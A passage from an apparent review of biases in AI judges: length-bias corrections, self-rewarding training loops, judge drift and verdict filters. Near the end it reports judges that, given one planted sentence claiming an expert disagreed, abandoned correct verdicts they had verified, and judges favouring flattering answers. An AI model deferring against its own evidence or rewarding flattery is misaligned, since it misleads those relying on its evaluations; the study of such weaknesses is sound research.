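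Other recent papers find similar limits under different assumptions. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, consider a panel of judges whose scores reflect both quality and a bias they all share. They prove that, in a simple model of this, even unlimited scores don't reveal which of the two shared influences is quality. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study how to choose between options such as customer-service chatbots when the judge's bias can differ between options in any way. For any method that uses only the judge's scores, they construct two situations with identical scores but different best options. The method picks the wrong option at least half the time in at least one of them.

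### What a debiased score assumes

Software that fits a bias term still returns a definite value for it, and that value has to come from somewhere. In Xu and colleagues' model it comes from the prior, the assumptions about likely values that a Bayesian analysis starts with. Their prior says that the qualities and c are probably not far from zero. The verdicts determine apparent quality, φ, and the prior then splits it into quality and bias:

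estimated c = λN Cov(φ, x) / (λN Var(x) + 1/τ²)

N is the number of answers, and λ and τ set the strength of the prior. Suppose 15 of 30 answers are elaborated, with x = 1 for those and x = 0 for the others. With the paper's usual settings (λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1), the formula gives almost exactly the difference in average apparent quality between the elaborated and the plain answers. If that difference is 1.5, the estimated bias is 1.48. The estimate is the same whether the judge rewards empty elaboration or the judge is fair and the elaborated answers really are better.

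The correction therefore assumes that quality is uncorrelated with length in the pool. An earlier statistical model of ranking, in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022), makes the same assumption explicit. It requires the part of each score that the measured features don't explain to be uncorrelated with those features. *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024) instead assumes that this unexplained part is zero for most items. Either assumption gives a unique answer, but the two answers can differ for the same set of verdicts.

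In an earlier version of their paper, Xu and colleagues presented the model as estimating the judge's bias and removing it, and said that developers could safely switch it on without knowing whether a judge was biased. They criticise this mistake in the revised version, where they say that the prior produces the split between quality and bias, and that the result is correct only if the prior's assumption is correct. They also count it as a real drawback that recall fell from 0.86 to 0.79 when they applied the correction to a simulated judge with no bias.

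### Results for fifteen judges

The correction works well when its assumption holds. In the Moon pools it holds by design, because Xu and colleagues assigned the extra clauses almost independently of quality. Five cheap judges gained a lot from it:

| Judge | Pools | Recall, ranking by wins | Recall with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
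| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Only the first two gains are statistically significant on their own. The test treats each pool as one observation, so with five pools the p-value can't fall below 0.063, however large the effect. Llama's gain also appeared in a second set of ten pools, about Python and basic algorithms, where recall rose from 0.46 to 0.72.

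Of the other ten judges, Microsoft's Phi-4 gained 0.06 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.07. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did worse than random picks with or without the correction. The frontier judges gained nothing, because they already found all or nearly all of the top five. But Xu and colleagues had only one usable pool each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and no more than three for any other frontier judge. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly prefers padded answers, so a good result on one pool is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased.

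Among the 14 judges that could rank at all, those with higher initial recall gained less (a rank correlation of −0.84). This correlation is partly arithmetic, since a judge that starts with perfect recall cannot improve.

Running each comparison in both orders and taking a majority vote removes only position bias, so it left the five cheap judges' average recall at 0.61. A cruder length correction averaged 0.85 on the full data, the same as the full model. It ranks by wins, fits a straight line that predicts the scores from length, and subtracts those predictions from the scores. The matching results are what one would expect if the gain comes from the assumption the two methods share.

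### When length goes with quality

In real data, longer answers are often better, so correcting for length also removes some of the credit for their quality. Suppose the judge's length bonus is 0.5 and longer answers are also better by 1 on average. The model estimates a total difference of 1.5 and subtracts nearly all of it, so longer answers go from being overrated by 0.5 to being underrated by about 1. If the bonus is 1.5 and the real advantage only 0.5, the model still subtracts too much, but the error shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.5.

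Xu and colleagues simulated judges with known biases to find the correlation between quality and length at which the correction starts to do harm. That correlation was 0.50 in their standard setup. It was 0.22 with a true bias of 0.5 and 0.60 with a bias of 3, because the correction can overshoot a stronger bias by more before it does harm. It was also 0.22 in pools of just 15 answers. The settings of the prior hardly affected it. These figures can't serve as a threshold for a new task, because calculating the correlation requires trusted quality scores. But the benefit of the correction fell steadily as the correlation rose.

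Three existing datasets fit this pattern. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human quality scores, which tend to be higher for longer summaries. In tests for the paper's earlier version, the correction reduced recall on 20 SummEval articles from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, it reduced recall of the top two from 0.58 to 0.52. However, Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail, so some of that apparent harm may come from the correction removing a bias that the reference shares.

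Correcting for length and formatting worked well on LLMBar. On the adversarial subset discussed earlier, where the human labels favour the longer answer only 13% of the time, the correction raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%. Agreement rose from 63% to 80% on another adversarial subset and fell only from 94% to 93% on the natural pairs.

This supports the method less than it seems to. Xu and colleagues fitted this correction to human labels and tested it on held-out pairs, so the labels supplied the information that comparisons lack. Always choosing the shorter answer would also have matched the human labels about 87% of the time on the first subset.

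### Judging the same content short and long

A developer who controls how the answers are written can measure the bias by writing the same content in a short and a long version and giving both the same quality score in the model. When the judge compares the two, quality cancels and only the length bonus and the position term remain. If the judge picks the long version 82% of the time after allowing for position, the bonus is 1.5. Credit can no longer be moved from the length bonus to quality, because that would require raising the long version's quality without raising the short version's.

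Xu and colleagues tried this with four open-weight judges, using between 8 and 40 pieces of content per pool. When they gave each version its own quality score, the likelihood was flat, as before. When they analysed the same verdicts with one score shared by the two versions, the log-likelihood varied by 10.8 to 172.7 nats across values of c within one unit of the best one. Each nat multiplies the likelihood by about 2.7, so even the smallest variation, 10.8 nats, means the verdicts are about 49,000 times more likely under the best value than under the worst one tried.

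The design still fails if the selection rule starts sending only long versions to the judge because they win. The data then no longer contain the contrast needed to estimate c.

The method replaces one assumption with another, that the extra words don't change the quality, which is easier to check because people can compare the two versions directly. If they prefer the long version by 0.3 on the log-odds scale, a measured bonus of 1.5 contains only 1.2 of bias. The result also applies only to the kind of padding tested. GPT-4o-mini chose the version with authoritative-sounding clauses in every pair with equal content, but marked answers down for obvious filler. A bonus measured with one kind of padding could therefore have the wrong sign for another.

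Shin and Sala use the same idea for panels of small open-weight judges. They rewrite some of the inputs to change their formatting, length or presentation, measure how each judge's scores move, and then reduce the influence of the changes that moved them. With 32 rewritten inputs for each type of change, this beat every existing way of combining judges on 11 of 12 datasets. On average, the error in numerical scores was 7.4% lower than with the best alternative for each dataset, and accuracy on yes-or-no and preference tasks was 2.2 percentage points higher. Eight inputs per type gave most of the gain on the scoring tasks. Creating the rewrites takes no human labels, but Shin and Sala used labelled data to decide which types of change to include and how strongly to correct for them. They also warn that it's hard to guarantee that a rewrite leaves quality unchanged.

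Another option is to make all the answers the same length. The length difference is then zero in every comparison, so the bonus has no effect and doesn't need to be estimated. Zarei and colleagues did this for their summaries. Only 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts, and 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's, came within 10% of the requested word count. A program counted the words and requested new drafts until the length was right, which worked for all but 4 of 800 summaries. This method suits a developer who can generate new answers, but it's less useful for ranking existing ones, since shortening them may change their quality.

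### Using anchor labels as a switch

When rewriting isn't practical, Xu and colleagues suggest using a small set of anchor labels to decide whether to apply the correction. They rank the answers with and without it, and apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchor labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does.

In the earlier version's test, with 60 anchors per pool, the gate switched the correction on in 80% of the pools where elaboration was empty and in none of the pools where it was a sign of quality. Applying the correction to the second group of pools would have cut recall from 0.48 to 0.02. The revised paper reports that the gate never wrongly enabled the correction in 6,000 decisions with at least 10 anchors. It puts the upper limit on the error rate at 6%, which is high for so many decisions, presumably because they reuse far fewer independent pools.

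The gate can only select one of two rankings. If half of the judge's preference for length is justified, both rankings are wrong, and the gate selects the more accurate one.

The cost depends on who supplies the anchors. Xu and colleagues budget $0.14 for 40 of them and reuse the decision for other pools of the same kind. Comparisons then cost $0.014 per pool with GPT-4o-mini, for a recall of 0.89, and $0.28 with GPT-5.1, for a recall of 0.93. But at about a third of a cent each, the anchors must come from a stronger AI judge, whose own bias toward length could distort the gate's decision. Forty human labels would cost roughly $40 or more at the prices Lambert gives, so GPT-4o-mini with the gate would become cheaper than GPT-5.1 only after about 150 pools.

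Ao and colleagues prove that if the choice of cases for people to check depends on the judge's scores, for example because people check only the doubtful ones, a plain average of the human results can stay wrong even with unlimited checks. The simplest safeguard is to pick those cases at random.

### Choosing comparisons to find the top five

Adaptive selection does save money once the model ranks by something close to quality. Xu and colleagues' selection rule gives each possible comparison a score with three factors:

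p(1 − p) × (variance of the estimated quality gap) × (doubt about A's place + doubt about B's place)

The first factor is the information in a single verdict. The third factor is largest when each answer has an even chance of belonging in the top five, so the rule makes few comparisons involving answers that are clearly in or out of the top five. With the Llama judge and the length correction, the rule reached a recall of 0.82 after 120 comparisons, compared with 0.61 for rotating through the pairs. Without the third factor, the rule did no better than rotating.

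Bandit methods, the family that includes double Thompson sampling, are a more demanding comparison for the new rule. The version of Thompson sampling used here, adapted to top-k selection, draws a random set of plausible qualities and compares answers on either side of the resulting cut-off. LUCB compares the weakest-looking answer in the current top five with the strongest-looking one outside it. After 120 comparisons with Llama as the judge, the new rule scored 0.81, Thompson sampling 0.72 and LUCB 0.67. With Qwen, they scored 0.82, 0.77 and 0.71. The new rule also scored highest with the other three cheap judges, but there were too few pools to establish significance.

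With GPT-4o-mini, recall peaked at 0.89 after about 200 comparisons, then fell to 0.76 when all 870 were used. Xu and colleagues suggest that using a selected subset of comparisons may limit overfitting when the model doesn't quite match the judge, but they don't settle on an explanation.

All these tests used stored verdicts, so judging the same pair again would have returned the same answer. Real judges are less consistent. For 43% of pairs, an open-weight judge's probability of picking the first answer was between 0.2 and 0.8. Xu and colleagues therefore reran the test on ten pools, drawing a new verdict from these probabilities each time. Their rule still beat rotation by a significant margin at three of the four budgets tested, and a rule that targets overall uncertainty at two of them. It stayed slightly ahead of Thompson sampling and LUCB, but no longer by a statistically significant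 margin at any budget. One weakness is that the rule always picks the highest-scoring pair, so it repeats that pair until the model is next refitted, while the random draws in Thompson sampling spread the comparisons over different pairs.

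## What happens when extremes are chosen and the process repeats

Many pipelines generate a batch of answers to each prompt, score them all, and train on the pair with the highest and lowest scores. Some then repeat the process with the newly trained model. In the simplest case, picking the extremes enlarges differences in quality and differences in length by the same factor, so it doesn't concentrate the judge's bias. Repetition can compound a bias, but only under certain conditions.

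### The best and worst of sixteen

Suppose that in one round, the quality and length of a model's answers vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's length bonus c is 0.5. The judge makes no random errors, so it always ranks answers by apparent quality, which is quality plus 0.5 times length. The variance of apparent quality is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and length contributes 0.25 of that, or 20%.

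Let d be the average gap in apparent quality between the chosen and the rejected answer, in standard deviations. It is 1.13 for a random pair and 3.53 for the best and worst of 16. If σ_q, σ_x and σ_φ are the standard deviations of quality, length and apparent quality, the chosen answer leads on average by

quality gap = d × σ_q² / σ_φ

length gap = d × cσ_x² / σ_φ

In a random pair, the chosen answer is better by 1.01 and longer by 0.50. When the pair is the best and worst of 16 candidates, the chosen answer is better by 3.16 and longer by 1.58. Both gaps roughly triple. Their ratio stays at 2 to 1 because d cancels, and it would stay the same with 100 candidates.

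The labels are also far more accurate for extreme pairs. The chosen answer is the worse one in fewer than 0.1% of them, compared with 15% of random pairs. Training a model with DPO on extreme pairs instead of random ones would strengthen the pushes towards length and quality by the same factor.

Length accounts for more of the variance in apparent quality when the candidates become similar in actual quality, as they may once a model answers most prompts well. If the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, length's share rises to 80%.

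| Standard deviation of quality | Candidates | Length's share of variance | Length gap | Quality gap | Chosen answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 0.50 | 1.01 | 15% |
| 1 | 16 | 20% | 1.58 | 3.16 | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 80% | 1.01 | 0.13 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 80% | 3.16 | 0.39 | 11% |

The judge in the last two rows has the same bias as before, and 89% of the labels are still right, but the extreme pairs now differ eight times as much in length as in quality.

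If the process repeats, and each round of training moves the model's average answer halfway to the average chosen answer, the effect depends on the spread of quality. With 16 candidates and the wide spread, a round adds 0.39 to length and 0.79 to quality. With the narrow spread, it adds 0.79 to length and only 0.10 to quality. In either case, if the spread stays fixed, the steps add up but don't get larger. The drift speeds up only if something changes between rounds. Quality can saturate, as in the table, or the judge's bias can grow because the judge is trained on its own verdicts.

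The number of candidates does matter when a bias feature has a longer tail than quality. If one answer in 50 rambles on so long that its length bonus makes the judge pick it over any ordinary answer, such an answer appears in 4% of random pairs, 28% of batches of 16 and 98% of batches of 200. This is the earlier problem of confident errors, which arises when the bonus is more than twice the quality gap, and large batches make it much more likely.

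### Extremes among two hundred candidates

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled between 5 and 200 answers per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the answers with ArmoRM, a trained reward model, then used DPO to train each model on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. As the number of answers per prompt increased, results on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or declined, in one case after a slight rise.

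They then took seven answers from each batch of 200, which were the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair. In most cases, pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below worked best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the best answer with the worst. A narrow pair, with answers one and two standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%.

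The details suggest that this result doesn't come from scoring errors collecting at the extremes. The highest-scoring answer worked well as the chosen answer, and the trouble came from using the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. A length bias with a long tail should do its damage at the top, where the overlong answers would be. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the best-and-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. Another possibility is that the worst of 200 answers is so obviously bad that rejecting it teaches the model little.

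The paper's remedy is to pair the best answer in the whole batch with the worst of five. Performance then mostly rose as the batch grew, and a different reward model gave similar results. With 400 candidates, the remedy scored 49.1%, against 42.0% for pairing the best and worst of all 400. However, the paper cites an earlier result of 48.2% for ordinary best-and-worst selection from only five candidates, so the other 395 answers added only 0.9 percentage points. The experiments cover a single round and use trained reward models to score the answers, so they are weak evidence about repeated rounds or the biases of prompted judges.

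### Small differences can teach large ones

The halfway assumption above may be far too cautious. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three sections with bold headings and the rejected answer had two. After training, the model's average rose from 5.9 such sections per answer to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading.

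Control experiments confirmed that the difference between the answers was responsible. Training the model to imitate the three-section answers lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which both answers had three sections left it at 6.1, and DPO with the preference reversed cut it to 1.1. DPO had evidently trained the model to increase the number of headings, and the increase went far beyond anything in the data.

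Every pair in this experiment differed in the same way. In ordinary data, the chosen answer is longer in some pairs and shorter in others, so the effect would be weaker. But the result shows how one round could produce answers well outside the range where anyone had validated the judge. In a loop, those answers become the next round's candidates.

Quality doesn't seem to extrapolate as readily. Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen models of different sizes, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance improved as the average quality gap between paired answers widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. If a style feature can keep growing after the gains from quality have levelled off, a loop will tend towards the cases in the last two rows of the table above.

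Their mathematical analysis points the same way. It concerns a simple classifier, the student, that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. Given enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student improves with high probability if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

Here α measures how closely a classifier matches the ideal one, where 1 is a perfect match. The subscripts c, r and 0 stand for the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The overlap is large when the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing errors.

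As the loop improves the student from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor (1 − α_0²) falls from 0.75 to 0.19, so the same pair of teachers provides only about a quarter as much useful signal. The overlap is usually close to zero when the teachers are unrelated to the student, which is why Geng and colleagues can expect learning to succeed. Their proof doesn't cover a model that judges its own answers, because that model is its own teacher and its errors as a judge could easily line up with its errors as a writer.

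### Length over repeated rounds

The best-documented loops date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so their figures illustrate the mechanism but shouldn't be read as forecasts. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B judge its own answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers per prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a DPO pair, and the model trained on these pairs started the next round.

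The average length of the model's answers to AlpacaEval prompts, presumably in characters, rose from 1,092 to 1,552 after one round and to 2,552 after two. The jump from an increase of 460 to one of 1,000 looks like compounding, though the second round's larger training set (6,942 pairs, against 3,964 in the first) could explain much of the acceleration. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge and no correction for length, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%.

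Some of that improvement was probably real. When Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, later versions had a larger lead over a baseline model. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%. Neither result rules out a growing length bias, because human raters may also favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gains.

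Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured the length gap between chosen and rejected answers when the pairs were selected. Their method, DICE, starts with a model already trained with DPO and uses its implicit reward instead of a prompted judge. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the ones with the highest and lowest implicit reward form the next training pair. In the first round, the chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

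To counter this, Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character from the implicit reward, choosing the penalty that brought the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. The chosen answers were then 21 characters shorter on average than the rejected ones. After one round of training on such pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr wrote answers of 2,109 characters, compared with 2,570 without the penalty. The penalty raised its length-corrected win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%, and even its uncorrected win rate from 15.4% to 19.3%. Doubling the penalty shortened the answers to 876 characters and cut the length-corrected rate to 14.4%.

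Like the length correction that Xu and colleagues examined, the penalty rests on an assumption, here that the better answer should be no longer than the worse one on average. This happened to work well here. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing half of the new pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the model's original DPO training. This raised the length-corrected win rate but did not by itself shorten the answers, which still averaged 2,600 characters without the penalty.

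In a loop run for comparison, the model scored its own answers using a judging prompt. Zephyr's length-corrected win rate was 15.4% after one round and 14.1% after two, while the uncorrected rate stayed just under 18%. The differences are small, but they would fit a second round that mostly taught the model to write more.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from a team at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, describes a gentler form of length control. Each answer's score is the average of 11 judgments. Answers close to the top score count as equally good, and the shortest becomes the chosen answer. Among answers close to the bottom score, the longest becomes the rejected one. A setting called ρ determines how close an answer must be to join either group. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, every answer above 4.2 is in the top group.

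Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stayed close to 2,000 characters, while its length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But the team had to adjust ρ to keep the length steady. In the fourth round, the average would have been 2,212 characters without length control. A ρ of 0.3 reduced it only to 2,127, while a ρ of 0.4 reduced it to 2,003. In a parallel loop that didn't train the judge, a ρ of 0.1 was enough. The process still favoured longer answers, and the rule had to counteract this in each round.

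### Drift in the judge

Length control acts on the answers, but a loop can also change the judge. In Meta-Rewarding, the model writes answers, judges them, and acts as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own judgments of the same answer to pick the more accurate one. In the first two rounds, DPO then trains the model to judge more like the winner.

The meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second, a rise in log-odds from about 0.5 to 3.7. This is the clearest case of compounding in these studies. There is no good general reason to prefer the higher of two scores for the same answer, unless the judge tends to be too harsh.

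The selection rule may have made this worse. For each prompt, the team trained the judge on the answer whose 11 scores varied most, reasoning that the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer, and the team used the best- and worst-rated judgments as the training pair. A preference for high scores has the most effect when the scores vary widely, and choosing the two extremes then produces pairs that differ sharply in score.

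The judge scored a fixed set of answers from the original model before and after training, and its mean score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The answers were the same, so the increase can't reflect better writing. Scores bunched near the maximum also leave less room to show differences in quality, which is another way the saturated case can arise.

The paper's measure of position bias also rose, from 44% to 68% overall and from 48% to 88% when the two judgments gave the same score, which left the meta-judge less basis for choosing between them. The bias grew even though the meta-judge saw each pair in both orders and the team gave less weight to wins in the favoured slot. The team stopped training the judge after the second round and named both biases as limitations of the method.

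A judge can acquire a strong new bias while its average accuracy rises slightly. On pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, this judge agreed with GPT-4 about 57% of the time in the first round and 60% in the fourth, excluding ties.

### Loops that decline because of noise

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that self-rewarding loops accumulate bias because they force a model to choose between answers of similar quality. They ran two rounds of such a loop, in which models of about 7 billion parameters ranked five of their own answers by implicit reward. They measured accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions with known answers, so no AI judge could distort the results. Llama-2's average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 48.0% after one round and to 40.1% after two. Llama-3, which started at 80.2%, barely changed.

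A consistent bias may not be the main cause. Wang, He and colleagues checked whether successive versions of the Llama-3 model ranked the same answers in the same way. The first two versions picked the same best and worst answers for only 3% of prompts, while two random rankings of five answers would agree on both 5% of the time. If the versions had shared a fixed preference for length, they would have agreed much more often. The labels look mostly like noise, and training on confident but arbitrary labels could do a lot of damage on its own.

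Their remedy uses this consistency to set how far training trusts the labels. If two versions of the model order 73% of answer pairs the same way, training gives a weight of 0.73 to the labels as they stand and 0.27 to the same labels reversed. The loss for a single pair is then lowest when the chosen answer leads by about 1 in implicit reward, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the lead widens. With this change, Llama-2 ended at 50.5% and Llama-3 at 83.4%. A simpler penalty on the size of the lead also prevented most of Llama-2's decline, leaving it at 48.1%.

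The method can't detect a systematic bias, because two versions that both favour long answers will agree with each other. It also uses one consistency figure for the whole dataset, so it treats a doubtful pair and an obvious one alike.

The same experiments show that repetition isn't harmful in itself, since the loop that made Llama-2 worse improved it when the labels were better. When an external reward model chose the pairs, helped by the correct answers to the test-style questions, Llama-2 rose from 49.4% to 59.4% over the same two rounds.

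### Self-preference and sycophancy

None of these studies tracked self-preference or sycophancy from round to round, and direct evidence of how either changes appears to be missing. The single-round evidence still has fairly clear implications.

When a model judges only its own answers, a preference for its usual style can still affect the ranking, because some answers will be more typical of it than others. A preference for its own name can't, since it wrote every candidate. Selecting on an implicit reward comes close to building in the style preference, because the loop favours whatever the previous round encouraged. In a pool with several authors, including models from the judge's own family, self-preference could also increase that family's share of the chosen answers over time.

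Sycophancy should matter most once quality has stopped improving. The judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually chose the flattering version when the content was the same, and late in a loop more pairs would have nearly the same content. Flattery is also harder to control than length, because a program can count characters and subtract a penalty, but detecting flattery needs another judge.

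### Varied candidates

Saturation lets bias dominate, so a natural countermeasure is to keep the candidates different in quality. Answers from several models vary more in quality than repeated samples from one, and Melikidze and colleagues' gains from large gaps nearly vanished when they removed the smaller models from their pool.

Geng and colleagues went further and left out the judge. They always labeled the answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters as better than the answer from a model half that size, and used the pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as with the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o judged answers from much stronger models. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, but the average of the other ten benchmarks also rose, by about 4 points.

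A process that doesn't use a judge's verdicts can't feed back the judge's bias. But given the experiment with bold headings, even a slight difference in style between the large and small models could matter.

### When the judge sees earlier verdicts

In all these loops, verdicts affect later verdicts through training. They can also do so more directly, when a judge's prompt includes an earlier verdict. Many systems send a rejected answer back for revision and then judge it again, and the new prompt may include the earlier score. Others have a cheap judge screen the answers and pass its labels to a better one.

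Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how seeing an earlier score affects a model's rating. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one version of the prompt, a short note identified the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. That score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

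The note lowered the ratings of seven of the eight judges. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only about 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 went from giving mostly 5s to almost only 4s, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so a record of having failed seemed to be enough to lower the rating. But the note changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier score.

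Kapetanovic and colleagues tested single judgments, but in a revision loop the effect would compound, because one unlucky or biased rejection makes the next more likely. For example, a hypothetical judge might accept a good answer 70% of the time when shown no history and 48% of the time when shown an earlier rejection. If each judgment is otherwise independent, the chance that the answer is rejected three times in a row is 2.7% without the history and 8.1% with it.

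A similar effect appeared with real labels from a system that checks messaging campaigns against content rules. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 cases that an earlier classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did. In another 219 cases, which the classifier had got right, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A warning to ignore such information removed that loss on average. On a summarization task, however, the same kind of warning didn't reduce the drop in scores, and asking for step-by-step analysis made the drop larger.

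Judges that can look things up can also be swayed by a claim that an expert disagrees with them. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. The researchers added one sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's. This overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

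In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges in the study found the right evidence, drew the right conclusion and then deferred to the note anyway. They reversed themselves more often when they had investigated for longer. Notes from a domain expert had the most influence. Notes from an earlier AI judge, the case most relevant to a pipeline in which one judge screens for another, had the least, but their effect was still substantial.

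Even a false note sometimes helped, because the judge's first verdict was sometimes wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. Adding a warning not to rely on earlier reviews cut these figures to 5% and 12%. For a judge that would be right 80% of the time without the note, the note lowers accuracy by 8.4 percentage points without the warning and 1.6 points with it. The warning improves accuracy if the judge would be right more than about 58% of the time without the note.

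Brown and colleagues argue against hiding all earlier opinions, since a good one can prompt a useful check. The argument is weaker inside a loop, where the earlier opinion often comes from the same judge or a closely related model and so adds little information. The simplest protection in that case is to leave the earlier opinion out of the prompt.

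## Whether confidence filters and extra judges catch the errors

Developers usually filter a judge's verdicts before using them. They run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that flip, keep only confident verdicts, or require several judges to agree. Each safeguard keeps only clear-cut verdicts, so each is a form of decisive-pair selection after judging. These safeguards work well against errors that make a verdict unstable, but they miss a bias strong enough to make the wrong verdict clear-cut.

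### Discarding verdicts that flip

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open-weight judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with objectively correct answers. Swapping the order of the answers flipped the verdict on 32% to 50% of pairs, depending on the judge. The verdict in the original order agreed with the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs that didn't flip and on 47% to 51% of those that did. Agreement on the flipping pairs had to be near 50%, because the two verdicts on each pair contradict each other and exactly one is right. A filter that discards flipping pairs therefore helps by removing labels that are about as accurate as chance, but 31% to 40% of the labels it keeps are still wrong.

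Discarding verdicts that change with the order of the options can also remove a lot of data. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a Qwen3.5 judge of image edits reversed 61% of its verdicts when the order changed, but only 10.5% when given the same prompt again. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research proposals, ten judges kept their verdict on 71% to 93% of pairs and GPT-4o on 45%. The loss may not matter much for a leaderboard. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency are often the least important for recovering a human ranking.

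The log-odds model shows what the filter does to biases other than position. If the apparent gap between answers A and B is a, the position term is b, and the two verdicts are otherwise independent, the odds that A rather than B wins both times are

e^(a + b) × e^(a − b) = e^(2a)

The position term cancels and the apparent gap doubles. But the apparent gap includes the length bonus, so the filter doubles that as well.

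In the earlier example with three kinds of pairs, the quality gap is 1, the length bonus is 1.5 and the position term is 1. A single verdict in a random order is right 66% of the time. The filter keeps 57% of the pairs, and its verdicts on those are right 78% of the time. However, when the better answer is the shorter one, accuracy falls from 40% to 27%. In pairs of unequal length, the longer answer wins 90% of the time after filtering, up from 75%, while people would choose it 50% of the time. A reward model that can represent both features would learn weights of 2 for quality and 3 for length, compared with the judge's own weights of 1 and 1.5. The ratio is the same, so the filter makes the labels look more trustworthy without changing how the model ranks answers.

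Verdicts that survive the swap can be consistent with one another and still be biased. Zarei and colleagues checked the surviving verdicts for cycles, in which summary A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and found them in at most 1.7% of the usable sets of three. But a judge that always picked the longer summary would never produce a cycle.

Developers can also let the judge declare a tie. When Zarei and colleagues combined this option with a written analysis of each summary, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. Much of the improvement came from ties. The judges called 51% to 67% of comparisons equal in both orders and picked a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%.

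Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders keeps every pair and largely cancels the position bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that this changed the accuracy of eight judges by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Like filtering, averaging does not remove the length bias that held back Xu and colleagues' cheap judges.

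### Keeping only confident verdicts

A confidence filter can come with a statistical guarantee. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let the developer choose a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and then find a confidence threshold that meets it. They collect human preferences on about 500 comparisons, start with a very strict threshold and relax it step by step. At each step, they take the comparisons where the judge's confidence is above the threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. They stop at the last threshold where this bound is no more than 10%.

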